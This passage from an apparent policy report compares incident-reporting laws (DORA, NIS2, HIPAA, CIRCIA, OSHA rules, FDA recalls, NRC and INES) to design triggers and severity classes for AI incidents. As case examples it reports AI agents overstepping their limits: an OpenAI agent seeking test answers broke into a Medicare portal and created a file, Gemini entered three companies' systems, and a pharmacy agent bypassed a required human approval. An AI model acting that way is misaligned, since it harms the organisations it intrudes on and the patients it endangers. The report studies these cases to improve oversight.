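Among DORA's provisions, the special treatment of intrusions is the closest to a trigger for agent incidents. It is what this report calls a pre-harm trigger. The Commission reasons that an intrusion may have serious consequences that aren't visible yet, so a firm shouldn't wait for damage before reporting it.

But the intrusion has to be "malicious", which the victim can't determine from its logs. If an AI agent looking for answers to a test broke into a bank, the bank would presumably report the intrusion as malicious at first, then learn weeks later that no person had intended it. It is unclear whether the classification should then change, and a change would be odd because the intruder reached the same files. An AI version of this trigger should leave out "malicious" and keep "successful" and "unauthorised", which the victim can usually confirm.

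#### One threshold or two

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers sectors from energy to cloud computing. It defines a significant incident with words such as "severe" and "considerable". In 2024 the Commission added numerical thresholds for some digital businesses, which must report an incident that meets any one of them. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. Another threshold is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

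The bank's outage would have been reportable at once if it had happened at a cloud provider, with 8% of EU users affected for 1 hour 50 minutes. Requiring two thresholds, as DORA does, reduces false alarms from events that are bad in only one respect, but it also misses events that are extremely bad in one respect. If an AI system killed one person in one country, with no outage, no data loss and little cost, the incident might meet a "two out of six" rule only if a newspaper reported it. NIS2's thresholds for digital businesses avoid that problem by listing death separately, and an AI scheme that combined thresholds would need to do the same.

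### When each clock starts

The reporting periods under these laws also start at different moments. To compare them, the last column below applies each law's timing to the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, although none of the laws was written for that case. OpenAI's agent entered the portal on 19 June 2026, OpenAI documented the break-in on 12 August, and it emailed the agency on 10 September.

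| Law | The clock starts when | Time allowed | Deadline in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The organisation discovers the breach, or would have with reasonable diligence | 60 days | 11 October, or as early as 18 August |
| GDPR | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours | 15 August |
| NIS2 | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | 13 and 15 August |
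| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | The company reasonably believes the incident occurred | 72 hours | 15 August |
| DORA | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours from awareness | 13 August, or 4 hours after a later classification |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The company finds the incident material | Four business days | None without such a finding |

OpenAI's email would have met HIPAA's ordinary deadline a month early, so a good starting point helps little if the notification period is too long. HIPAA's alternative starting point is more useful because it treats a breach as discovered on the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. In the Medicare case, that could have been any day from 19 June to 12 August. A regulator would have to argue about how soon a diligent company should find one bad run among billions, but the company would at least risk something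 by not searching.

DORA's approach is a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy. A firm gets time to classify an incident, but if it concludes within a day that the incident is major, its first report is due within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It can also downgrade the incident after reporting it. A firm that takes longer than a day to classify an incident as major must report it within four hours of doing so, which leaves some room for delay. An AI law could prevent that delay by requiring a preliminary report after 24 hours, even if the developer had not finished classifying the incident.

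Under CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, companies would also have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). This trigger works because a company always knows when it has paid. The closest equivalent in AI might be a developer's first message to a victim. If OpenAI had had to copy its email of 10 September to a national regulator within a day, the news might have reached the Australian government faster than through an inbox for bug reports. However, a developer could avoid the duty by not writing to the victim.

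None of CIRCIA's deadlines apply yet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. As a result, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA.

Part of the delay comes from a dispute over which incidents companies should have to report. Companies complained that the proposed definition would send CISA too many low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA held another round of public meetings in the spring, and the law, passed in 2022, still has no working trigger. Legislators who leave the definition of an AI incident to a later rule could face a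 similar wait.

### Presuming a breach until the company shows otherwise

HIPAA once relied on the kind of judgement test that AI developers would probably prefer. Under HHS's 2009 interim rule, an improper disclosure of health information counted as a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. The hospital or insurer that made the disclosure assessed the risk itself.

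When HHS asked for comments on the harm test, about 60 supported it and about 10 opposed it, according to the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013). Supporters, including hospitals, insurers and some members of Congress, argued that the organisation knew the most about the incident. They also warned that patients who received too many notices would become anxious and then stop reading them. The opponents were mostly consumer groups and other members of Congress. Some wanted a notice after every improper disclosure, which would leave the organisation no discretion, while others wanted a more objective test of what had happened to the data.

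HHS sided largely with the last group. Since 2013, an improper use or disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". It must consider at least four factors:

- what information was involved and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
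- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

HHS gave two main reasons. First, some organisations had read "significant risk" as a much higher bar than HHS intended, and it was unclear whether they should report when in doubt. Second, HHS had come to see harm to a patient as too subjective a test, which would lead different organisations to different results.

The new question is narrower, and a hospital can often answer it with evidence. Suppose police recover a stolen hospital laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the patient files. The hospital can then show that nobody acquired the information, and it doesn't have to predict what the thief might have done with it. If the hospital mails a letter to the wrong person and she opens it before reporting the mistake, she has viewed the information. That factor then counts against the hospital, although the others might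 outweigh it.

HHS also rejected two stricter options. It thought requiring notice after every improper disclosure would be expensive and often pointless, for example when a fax goes to the wrong doctor, who calls to say he has destroyed it. It also declined to require an independent assessor, partly because organisations that bear the burden of proof have "adequate incentive" to assess the risk properly. This second argument is weaker, because an organisation that expects no investigation may not worry much about having to prove its case.

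#### A presumption for AI incidents

AI regulators could use a presumption as a compromise between a fixed rule and the developer's judgement. They would presume an incident serious if an observable event occurred, and the developer could rebut that presumption with evidence. For example, if a developer's agent enters another organisation's system without permission, regulators might treat the incident as serious unless the developer demonstrates a low probability that the agent read, copied or changed anything non-public.

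In the Medicare case, the old HIPAA approach would have let OpenAI conclude that significant harm to anyone was unlikely, because the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Under the presumption, finding no evidence of harm wouldn't be enough. The agent had retrieved non-public data and created a file, so OpenAI couldn't have rebutted the presumption and would have had to report.

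Google would have had a better chance in the Gemini case, because the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real. But Google would have needed to show what the model had read before it stopped, and the three companies could have checked that account against their own logs. At present, Google can decide that the break-ins don't need disclosure, and it doesn't have to show anyone its reasoning.

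The presumption also handles the pharmacy example better than a simple rule does. If the trigger is an agent bypassing a required human approval, both versions of the incident start in the serious class. In the version where staff catch the error after ten minutes, the pharmacy could use its records and a few phone calls to show that no patient skipped a tablet, which would move the incident to a lower class. The pharmacy would struggle to show this if staff took 36 hours and nine patients went into hospital, so that incident would probably stay in the serious class.

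A presumption doesn't help if its triggering event is too narrow. A presumption triggered by unauthorised entry would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so the drafter still has to choose the right events.

The bigger weakness is that the organisation itself decides first whether to notify. Under HIPAA, a hospital that concludes it needn't notify anyone keeps its assessment on file, and HHS may never see it. Florida's breach law, by contrast, lets a company skip notifying customers if it reasonably concludes, after consulting law enforcement, that the breach won't cause identity theft or other financial harm. But the company must send that conclusion to the state in writing within 30 days. A similar duty for AI developers would let a regulator read a sample of these conclusions and see which companies decided suspiciously often that they didn't need to notify anyone.

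## Why self-grading goes wrong: disagreement and under-reporting

If a regulator read a sample of companies' decisions not to notify, as Florida could, it would probably find some incidents that seem to be graded too low. Some of those grades would come from honest people who read the same facts differently, and others from companies that wanted a lower grade. Clearer wording and training can reduce honest disagreement, but they do little about a company that expects to gain by keeping quiet.

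### Measuring disagreement

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, because a simple percentage flatters raters who put nearly everything in one class. Suppose two people grade 100 incidents, and each calls 90 of them minor and 10 serious. If they handed out those grades at random, they would still agree on about 82 incidents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Suppose they actually agree on 84. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

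κ = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

These two people agree on only two of the ten incidents that each called serious, even though their overall agreement is 84%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By convention, researchers call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For scales with ordered levels, they often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of three levels more than a gap of one.

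### Software flaws

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack requires action by a user. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a class from "none" to "critical". This procedure looks much more like a rule than a criterion such as "significant harm" does, which might make assessors more likely to agree.

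People grading the same flaw often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to grade common flaws. Of those who graded a flaw that lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, 58% said an attack would need action by a user and the rest said it wouldn't, partly because they disagreed about whether visiting the page counts. Participants also disagreed about "scope", which is about whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. One said that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and participants split about 60 to 40 on every flaw the researchers used to test it.

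Nine months later, 59 of the participants regraded two flaws, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity class. Of the 118 repeat grades, 51 changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. The nearly even split suggests noise rather than bias, which makes sense because nobody had a stake in the answers. But a company could still change an incident's class by asking the same engineer again later.

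Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who knew the official documentation's rules for tricky cases were more accurate. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation. A formula doesn't remove judgement if the assessor can see which answers lead to which class. One participant claimed that an attacker would need physical access because that answer produced the low score the participant thought the flaw deserved.

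Published scores differ too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with those from software makers, researchers and other organisations. They differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61%. Microsoft also gave different ratings to flaws in the same group in 75 of 159 groups with the same description, type of weakness and product. Some differences between organisations are legitimate. For example, a flaw can be less dangerous in a version of Linux that turns on extra protection by default.

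There is only weak evidence that software makers grade their own flaws leniently. Zhang and colleagues report that when software makers disagreed with the database, they tended to score flaws about 1.2 points above a statistical baseline. That baseline is about 1.5 points below the database, so the makers' scores are probably a fraction of a point lower than the database's. However, these scores are public and other experts can examine the same flaws, a check that a developer grading an AI incident privately doesn't face.

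Practice seems to help raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After two practice examples, they answered 21 questions about each threat, but didn't calculate the final score or choose the class. Their answers led to the same class as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. That agreement rate isn't corrected for chance, and the raters had no money at stake. But a drafter could still give assessors worked examples and not let them calculate the score or choose the class.

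Software prompts seem less useful. In *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), 389 people recruited online graded flaws, some with a tool that highlighted key words in the descriptions. The tool didn't consistently make them more accurate, though it could make them more confident.

### AI incidents

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the severity of AI incidents. It has a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for each of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement. The taxonomy adds measurable criteria to an earlier list of harms so that ratings depend less on opinion.

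For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They read the same reports and followed the same instructions, but their weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31. They agreed more when assigning each incident to one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, with a kappa of 0.56. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result is some evidence against asking each developer to grade itself on a five-point scale.

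People seem to agree more when they are asked whether a particular event happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had raters check incident reports against precise questions. One question was used to count incidents in which self-driving cars caused injury or property damage, and another to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Raters had to decide whether the harmful event had occurred and whether the case involved the kinds of people or systems the question covered.

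| What the raters decided | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| How severe each of ten kinds of harm was (MIT) | 0.31 |
| Which EU risk level applied (MIT) | 0.56 |
| Whether the harmful event occurred (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.80 for cars, 0.87 for chatbots |
| Whether the incident fitted the whole question (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.56 for cars, 0.68 for chatbots |

These figures come from different incidents and only two to four raters each, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It fits the case for triggers based on events but also complicates it, because raters agreed on whether a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm, which hospitals and courts don't keep on record. They may have agreed because the question was so specific. A drafter who can't find an external record may still gain a lot by replacing "serious" with a precise description.

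A larger project supports the same conclusion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked agreement on a random 150. Before the researchers discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on whether to flag a case as one of the worst.

Experts' views about which dangers matter most may not match incident records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking drawn from reported incidents. Agreement between the two, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. Prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into what a model reads, ranked first among experts but twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data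 and thirteenth among experts. Neither ranking is clearly right, since victims may not notice a prompt injection and so may not report it.

#### Letting a model do the grading

A regulator could avoid differences between companies' graders by having one language model grade every report. MIT already uses a model to classify incidents for its tracker. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. After they clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 also agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had originally agreed with each other. However, the researchers refined the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the test, and the reviewers' kappa of 0.31 on severity is an easy standard to meet.

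An earlier version had similar trouble with vague categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These gaps were more common for harms whose rating depends on how a report describes them than for countable harms.

Automated grading also can't correct for a report that leaves out the worst part of an incident. A model grading from Cruise's first written report would have rated the crash as less severe than it was.

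### When reporting pays

Even a developer that knows how serious an incident is may prefer not to report it. A simple model shows when staying silent costs less. Suppose reporting costs the developer *R* in legal fees, lost customers and management time. If the developer stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability *q*. The developer then still bears *R*, and with probability *d* the regulator proves that the developer broke the duty to report and fines it *F*.

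The expected cost of silence is therefore *q* × (*R* + *dF*). Reporting is cheaper when this is more than *R*, which means

*q* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *dF*).

The table assumes that reporting costs $20 million, an invented figure.

| Fine | Chance of proving the breach | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum per violation | 100% | 95% |
| $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeat violation | 100% | 87% |
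| $30 million, the federal bill's maximum for 30 days' delay | 100% | 40% |
| $100 million | 100% | 17% |
| $100 million | 30% | 40% |

Under California's fine, a developer that cared only about money would report only incidents that were almost certain to come out. With a $100 million fine, it would also report incidents that were much less likely to come out, but much of this effect disappears if the regulator can prove only three in ten breaches.

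The wording of the trigger affects that last number. If the trigger is "significant harm", a regulator has to prove that the developer's grade was wrong, and honest experts disagree so often that the developer can probably find one who will defend its grade. For a trigger such as "any hospital admission within seven days", the regulator needs the hospital's record and evidence that the developer knew. An external event also tends to raise the chance of exposure, because someone outside the company has a record of it.

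A drafter can also turn the formula around to find the fine that makes reporting worthwhile:

*F* > *R* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (*q* × *d*).

If an incident has a 10% chance of becoming public and the regulator can always prove the breach, the fine has to exceed $180 million to deter concealment. If the regulator can prove the breach only 30% of the time, the fine has to exceed $600 million. Few legislatures would approve fines of that size for a late report, so a law that covers well-hidden incidents needs to raise the chance of exposure or lower the cost of reporting.

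The model leaves out several things that would change the answer. Exposure often harms a company more than a voluntary report would, since customers and regulators may punish the concealment as well as the incident, and this makes reporting more attractive. But the managers who decide whether to report may not suffer the consequences themselves. Someone who expects to leave within a year, or who needs a product launch to go well next month, may accept a risk that is bad for the company. Many companies will also report because the law requires it, or because they want other developers to learn from the failure.

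The model also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can report an incident and give it a mild label. This is safer for the developer than not reporting, because it can point to the report later. It is also harder to punish, because the choice of label is partly a matter of judgment. The label can matter even when the developer doesn't intend to mislead. For example, OpenAI classified the wiki takeover as misalignment, a category with no reporting deadline.

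### Measuring what companies leave out

American workplace injuries provide some of the best evidence on under-reporting, because hospitals and insurers keep records separate from employers' reports. Employers must tell OSHA within 24 hours about injuries such as amputations and those that lead to in-patient admission. These triggers are about as easy to observe as any, but employers often don't report the injuries.

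According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018), employers reported 23,282 severe injuries between January 2015 and April 2017. OSHA's former head estimated that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported. Massachusetts health officials checked amputation reports against workers' compensation claims and found that, among the most serious cases, employers had reported only 38 of 120 (32%).

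Michigan has a more detailed comparison, because all 134 of its hospitals report work-related admissions to the state separately from employers. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the two sets of records by name, company, date and injury. It found that employers should have reported the admissions of 2,887 workers between 2016 and 2018 but reported 1,260, or 43.6%.

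The true share may be lower, because that calculation leaves out workers who appear in neither set of records. Hospitals reported 2,238 of the workers, and employers reported 611 of those, or 27%. If the two sources missed workers independently, the real total would be about 4,600 (1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611), and employers would have reported 27% of all cases. But serious, well-documented injuries are probably more likely to appear in both sources, which would make the real total higher still.

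In more recent figures from Michigan State University (2026), the official national count, which relies on employers, included 1,440 of the 2,163 work-related crushing injuries in Michigan in 2023 and 2024, or 67%. That count comes from general injury statistics rather than urgent reports, so it doesn't show that employers have become more honest. OSHA received 9,034 urgent reports of severe injuries in 2024. If employers still left out half, about 9,000 more went unreported.

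#### Why employers didn't report

Some under-reporting comes from ignorance of the rules rather than concealment. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General cites an evaluation that found many small and medium-sized employers didn't know about the new rule. Reilly and colleagues found that companies with at least 250 employees were more likely to comply, and those with ten or fewer were less likely. Ignorance should be less common among the largest AI developers, which have lawyers who read new laws, but it could be a bigger problem for the pharmacies and small firms that use their models.

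The same evaluation found that other employers chose not to report because they thought silence would cost them little, as the model predicts. In 2016, OSHA raised its standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000. If a report costs an employer $10,000 in management time and repairs (again an invented figure), reporting pays only if the chance of exposure is above 67%. That threshold assumes OSHA always imposes the penalty, but the auditors found that it had failed to impose one when it should have in 17 of the 21 late reports they examined. If the chance of a penalty is 20%, the threshold rises to 91%.

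These results suggest that an observable trigger may not make companies report. But researchers could calculate the shortfall, because an amputation leaves an insurance claim and a hospital admission leaves a record. If Massachusetts had instead required employers to report "significant hand injuries", they could have argued that the 82 missing cases weren't significant, and nobody could have said with confidence how many reports were missing. A regulator that knows the size of the shortfall can inspect the industries that under-report most, raise the fine, and check a few years later whether either helped.

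#### A similar check for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare AI incident data with an outside record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies testing these cars to report every collision, while the AI Incident Database relies mainly on the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses each source to sort the same 85 months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and trend of incidents.

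The news-based database and the DMV collision reports put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). This kappa measures agreement between two sources of data about the same industry, not agreement between people about severity, because nobody was grading individual incidents. The news-based database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the DMV received at least one collision report every month.

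The DMV's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so the difference doesn't mean that the press missed serious crashes. But a regulator without mandatory reports would get a poor picture of the trend from news coverage. Abraham and colleagues still think such data can help experts who know the industry.

### Gaming the trigger

Companies can also change what they do so that an incident never meets the trigger. Some of this is harmless or even useful. If outages longer than two hours are reportable, a bank may hurry to fix one before then, which also helps its customers.

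Medical thresholds are more worrying, because an employer's own clinic might close a cut with adhesive strips to keep it out of the injury log when stitches would heal better. Reilly and colleagues cite earlier federal findings that the policies of in-house medical departments contributed to poor injury records. An AI developer usually has no say in whether a hospital admits someone, but a hospital that uses an AI system that harms a patient decides whether to admit that patient and may also have to report the result. For that case, a drafter would need a trigger that somebody else controls, such as a death certificate or a transfer to another hospital.

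Most reporting clocks start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer can also avoid the duty to report by not looking. Suppose an unreported incident has a 20% chance of coming out, and the developer loses $20 million whether it reports the incident or the incident comes out some other way. If the incident comes out and the developer knew about it but stayed silent, it is also certain to be fined $100 million. A developer that doesn't know about the incident has an expected cost of $4 million (20% of $20 million). If it finds the incident, staying silent would cost it $24 million on average (20% of $120 million), so it reports and pays $20 million. Finding the incident has made it $16 million worse off, before counting the cost of the search.

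With a fine of $1 million, staying silent would cost the developer $4.2 million, so finding the incident would leave it only $0.2 million worse off. A higher fine therefore encourages developers to report what they know, but it also gives them a stronger reason not to look. This calculation leaves out the main benefit of looking, which is that the developer can fix a fault before it causes a worse incident. A law can also remove much of the problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents, as OpenAI proposed in California, or by counting the reporting deadline from when a diligent company would have noticed the incident.

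### Making reports cheaper and silence riskier

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky for a company by protecting it from some penalties if it reports promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours for AI incidents.

In the model, a safe harbour reduces the cost of a voluntary report but not the cost of exposure. Suppose it halves the cost of a report from $20 million to $10 million, while exposure still costs $20 million plus a $1 million fine for failing to report. If the regulator can always prove that failure, reporting is cheaper when the chance of exposure is above 48% (10 ÷ 21), compared with 95% without the safe harbour. Without a safe harbour, the fine would have to be $22 million to lower the threshold to 48%.

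Whether a law could halve the cost depends on where it comes from. Legislators can waive fines and stop plaintiffs from using a report as evidence, but they can't stop customers from leaving. If most of the cost comes from bad publicity, a safe harbour would have to keep reports confidential, and then neither the public nor other developers would learn much from them. Broad immunity would also encourage developers to report by limiting the compensation victims can get. A narrower version could protect the report itself and let victims sue with other evidence. It could also exclude reports that leave out important facts the company knew, so a company that did what Cruise did would not be protected.

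A safe harbour might also lead companies to file many trivial reports just to gain protection. Even without that incentive, Michigan employers sent in 257 reports that didn't meet the rule, about 17% of the total, including some for car crashes and emergency visits without an overnight stay. Those were easy to discard because the rule was specific. Sorting reports would take longer if someone had to judge whether the harm in each one was significant.

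Whistleblowers make it riskier for a company to hide an incident, and they matter most for incidents inside the company, where no outsider has a record. The chance of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each person has an independent 1% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative because colleagues influence one another, but secrets within small teams are probably the hardest to expose.

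Fear of losing a job can bring that 1% close to zero. In a federal study, 67% of occupational health practitioners had seen workers who feared dismissal or discipline for reporting an injury, according to *Federal Study Points to Widespread Underreporting of Injuries on the Job* (2009). When OSHA examined injury records between 2009 and 2012, interviews with employees suggested that the main causes of under-reporting were fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes. Legal protection helps only if employees can tell whether it covers them. An engineer who sees an agent enter another company's server can be fairly sure that this meets a trigger about unauthorised entry, but would struggle to judge whether it "materially increased catastrophic risk".

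Victims have less to fear from reporting and often more to gain, but they have to know that an AI system was involved. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't know this. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent responsible, which would make victims' reports much more useful. Some victims will still blame AI for harm it didn't cause, so a regulator would have to check their reports too.

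No single reporting channel is likely to be complete. Michigan's hospitals had no obvious reason to hide work injuries, but they still missed 649 of the 1,260 workers whose employers had reported them. This was partly because the state found cases mainly by looking for workers' compensation as the expected payer, which some records didn't list. An AI regulator that received reports from both developers and victims could compare the two lists in the same way, if both recorded enough detail, such as the date and the system involved, to match the reports.

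## Who may change a classification

Someone usually has to grade an incident before anyone fully understands it, so first grades are often wrong, as OpenAI's response to its early alert in the Hugging Face case suggests. A severity scheme therefore needs rules for reclassification, or moving an incident to a higher or lower class later. The drafter has to decide who can reclassify an incident, on what evidence and by when, whether they must publish their reasons, and who hears appeals.

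### Recalls: the regulator assigns the class

When a US company recalls a food, drug or medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the company, assigns the recall to Class I, II or III under the definitions in the eCFR. Class I means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death, and Class III means the product is unlikely to harm anyone. The company can start the recall before the FDA assigns a class.

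Under the July 2021 version of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, a committee of agency staff writes a health hazard evaluation, normally within two working days, or five if the product is no longer in distribution. The evaluation must cover how serious the hazard is, how likely it is, and its immediate and long-term consequences, according to FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*. Recall staff then normally choose the class within two days. They can reuse an earlier evaluation if the FDA has already dealt with nearly the same defect.

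The FDA can publicly list a recall as "not yet classified". An AI regulator could do the same, for example by announcing that an agent had entered a hospital's network and classifying the incident later. The public would then hear about the incident even if classification took weeks.

The committee must promptly re-evaluate the hazard when the FDA receives new data about injuries or illnesses, and at least every two weeks if data keep arriving. This requirement makes a low initial grade less likely to remain in place just because nobody reviewed it.

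Recall staff can assign Class II or III without management review, but a centre director or a delegate has to approve Class I, which makes the most serious class slightly harder to assign. It would be unwise to copy this rule in an AI scheme, and safer to require the extra approval for a low class instead.

The FDA can also test a contaminated salad without the grower's help, but an AI regulator would usually have to ask the developer for logs, and perhaps for access to the model. Its classification would therefore be less independent than it looked.

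### Banks and reactors: the company corrects its own report

Under DORA, a financial firm that has reported a major incident can later reclassify it as non-major. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) requires the firm to notify its authority of the change, but not to get the authority's consent. The firm can make the change only if it concludes that the incident "at no time" met the criteria for a major one.

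Those three words prevent a company from downgrading an incident by repairing the harm afterwards. Suppose the bank in the earlier example reports a major incident because it first estimates the downtime at 2 hours 10 minutes, and its server logs later show 1 hour 50 minutes. The bank can reclassify the outage. But if the first figure was right and the bank has since compensated every customer, the outage stays major. The same wording in an AI law would stop a developer from downgrading a break-in on the grounds that it had apologised and fixed the model.

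If a nuclear plant operator telephones the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about an event and later decides that the event wasn't reportable, the operator can call back to retract the notification and explain why. There is no time limit, although the NRC expects most retractions soon after engineers or managers finish their review. The NRC keeps both the original notification and the retraction in its database.

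Operators must file written reports within 60 days and can cancel one by letter. The NRC then deletes the cancelled report from its database of written reports. An AI regulator would do better to keep cancelled reports, since they would show which developers cancel unusually often.

Operators have much less freedom when an event turns out to be worse than they thought. During an event, they must report immediately if conditions worsen, the emergency class changes or the plant behaves in a way they don't understand. If they discover afterwards that they put an event in the wrong emergency class, the NRC expects a report within an hour of the discovery. Most reporting duties also cover events discovered up to three years after they happened.

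The duty to report unexplained behaviour would suit AI agents particularly well, because engineers often see that an agent has done something strange long before they can explain it. A developer under this duty would have to report the behaviour without waiting for an explanation.

The NRC bases its response to a voluntary notification on the event's safety significance, regardless of how the operator classified it. Services Australia, by contrast, relied on OpenAI's own label in the Medicare case. The NRC can check an operator's account because it has its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Few AI regulators have anything similar, so letting operators freely retract notifications is riskier for AI.

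### Fukushima's provisional ratings

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, and countries can submit provisional ratings while they are still gathering facts. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency, NISA, rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident Level 4 on 12 March, then raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7, the highest, on 12 April.

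*Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) attributes the Level 5 rating to damage to the reactor cores, the loss of cooling and rising radiation at the edge of the site. The move to Level 7 depended only on the total amount of radioactive material released into the air. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (METI, 2011), a notice from the ministry that oversaw NISA, gives two estimates of that total, both expressed as an equivalent amount of iodine-131. A release belongs in Level 7 if its iodine-131 equivalent exceeds several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

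| Source of the estimate | Method | Release (terabecquerels) | Share of Chernobyl's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | Forward from an analysis of the reactors | 370,000 | 7% |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | Backward from radiation monitoring data | 630,000 | 12% |

The second estimate is 70% higher than the first, but both are so far above the threshold that the difference didn't affect the class. The second also gives some support to using external evidence, because the commission based it on measured radiation rather than on an account of what had happened inside the reactors.

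When NISA reclassified the accident, it also began treating Units 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, though each had previously had its own Level 5 rating, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*. An AI regulator would face the same choice with Gemini's break-ins at three companies, which could count as three modest incidents or one larger one. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of where one AI incident ends and another begins as an open problem. Whoever may reclassify incidents should probably also be allowed to merge them.

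The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that NISA had submitted the new Level 7 rating (IAEA (2011)), but Japan remained responsible for it. Even this rating was provisional, and METI left the official level to a subcommittee of experts, who would decide once investigators had found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a repeat.

The word "provisional" makes it easier to raise a rating, because an agency can do so without admitting it was wrong. But the accident stayed at Level 5 for 25 days. That did limited damage because INES is mainly a way to tell the public how serious an event is, and Japan had started evacuating people long before April. If an AI incident's class determined who had to be warned, 25 days in the wrong class could do much more harm.

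Countries also differ in who settles disagreements over ratings. In Britain, users of the scale rate events, and a national officer reviews the ratings and acts as "arbiter of the final rating" if views conflict, according to ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. In a meeting with the NRC, American industry representatives warned that overrating a minor fuel problem could damage public confidence, and they asked for measurable criteria in place of qualitative ones. Companies may therefore support observable triggers, since a clear threshold also protects them from an overcautious official.

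### Why the English NHS dropped its serious-incident class

The *Serious Incident Framework*, published in 2015 by National Health Service (NHS) England, required a hospital to report a serious incident within two working days to its commissioner, the body that paid for the care. If in doubt, the hospital had to treat the incident as serious until evidence showed otherwise. It could downgrade the incident at any stage, but only with the commissioner's agreement.

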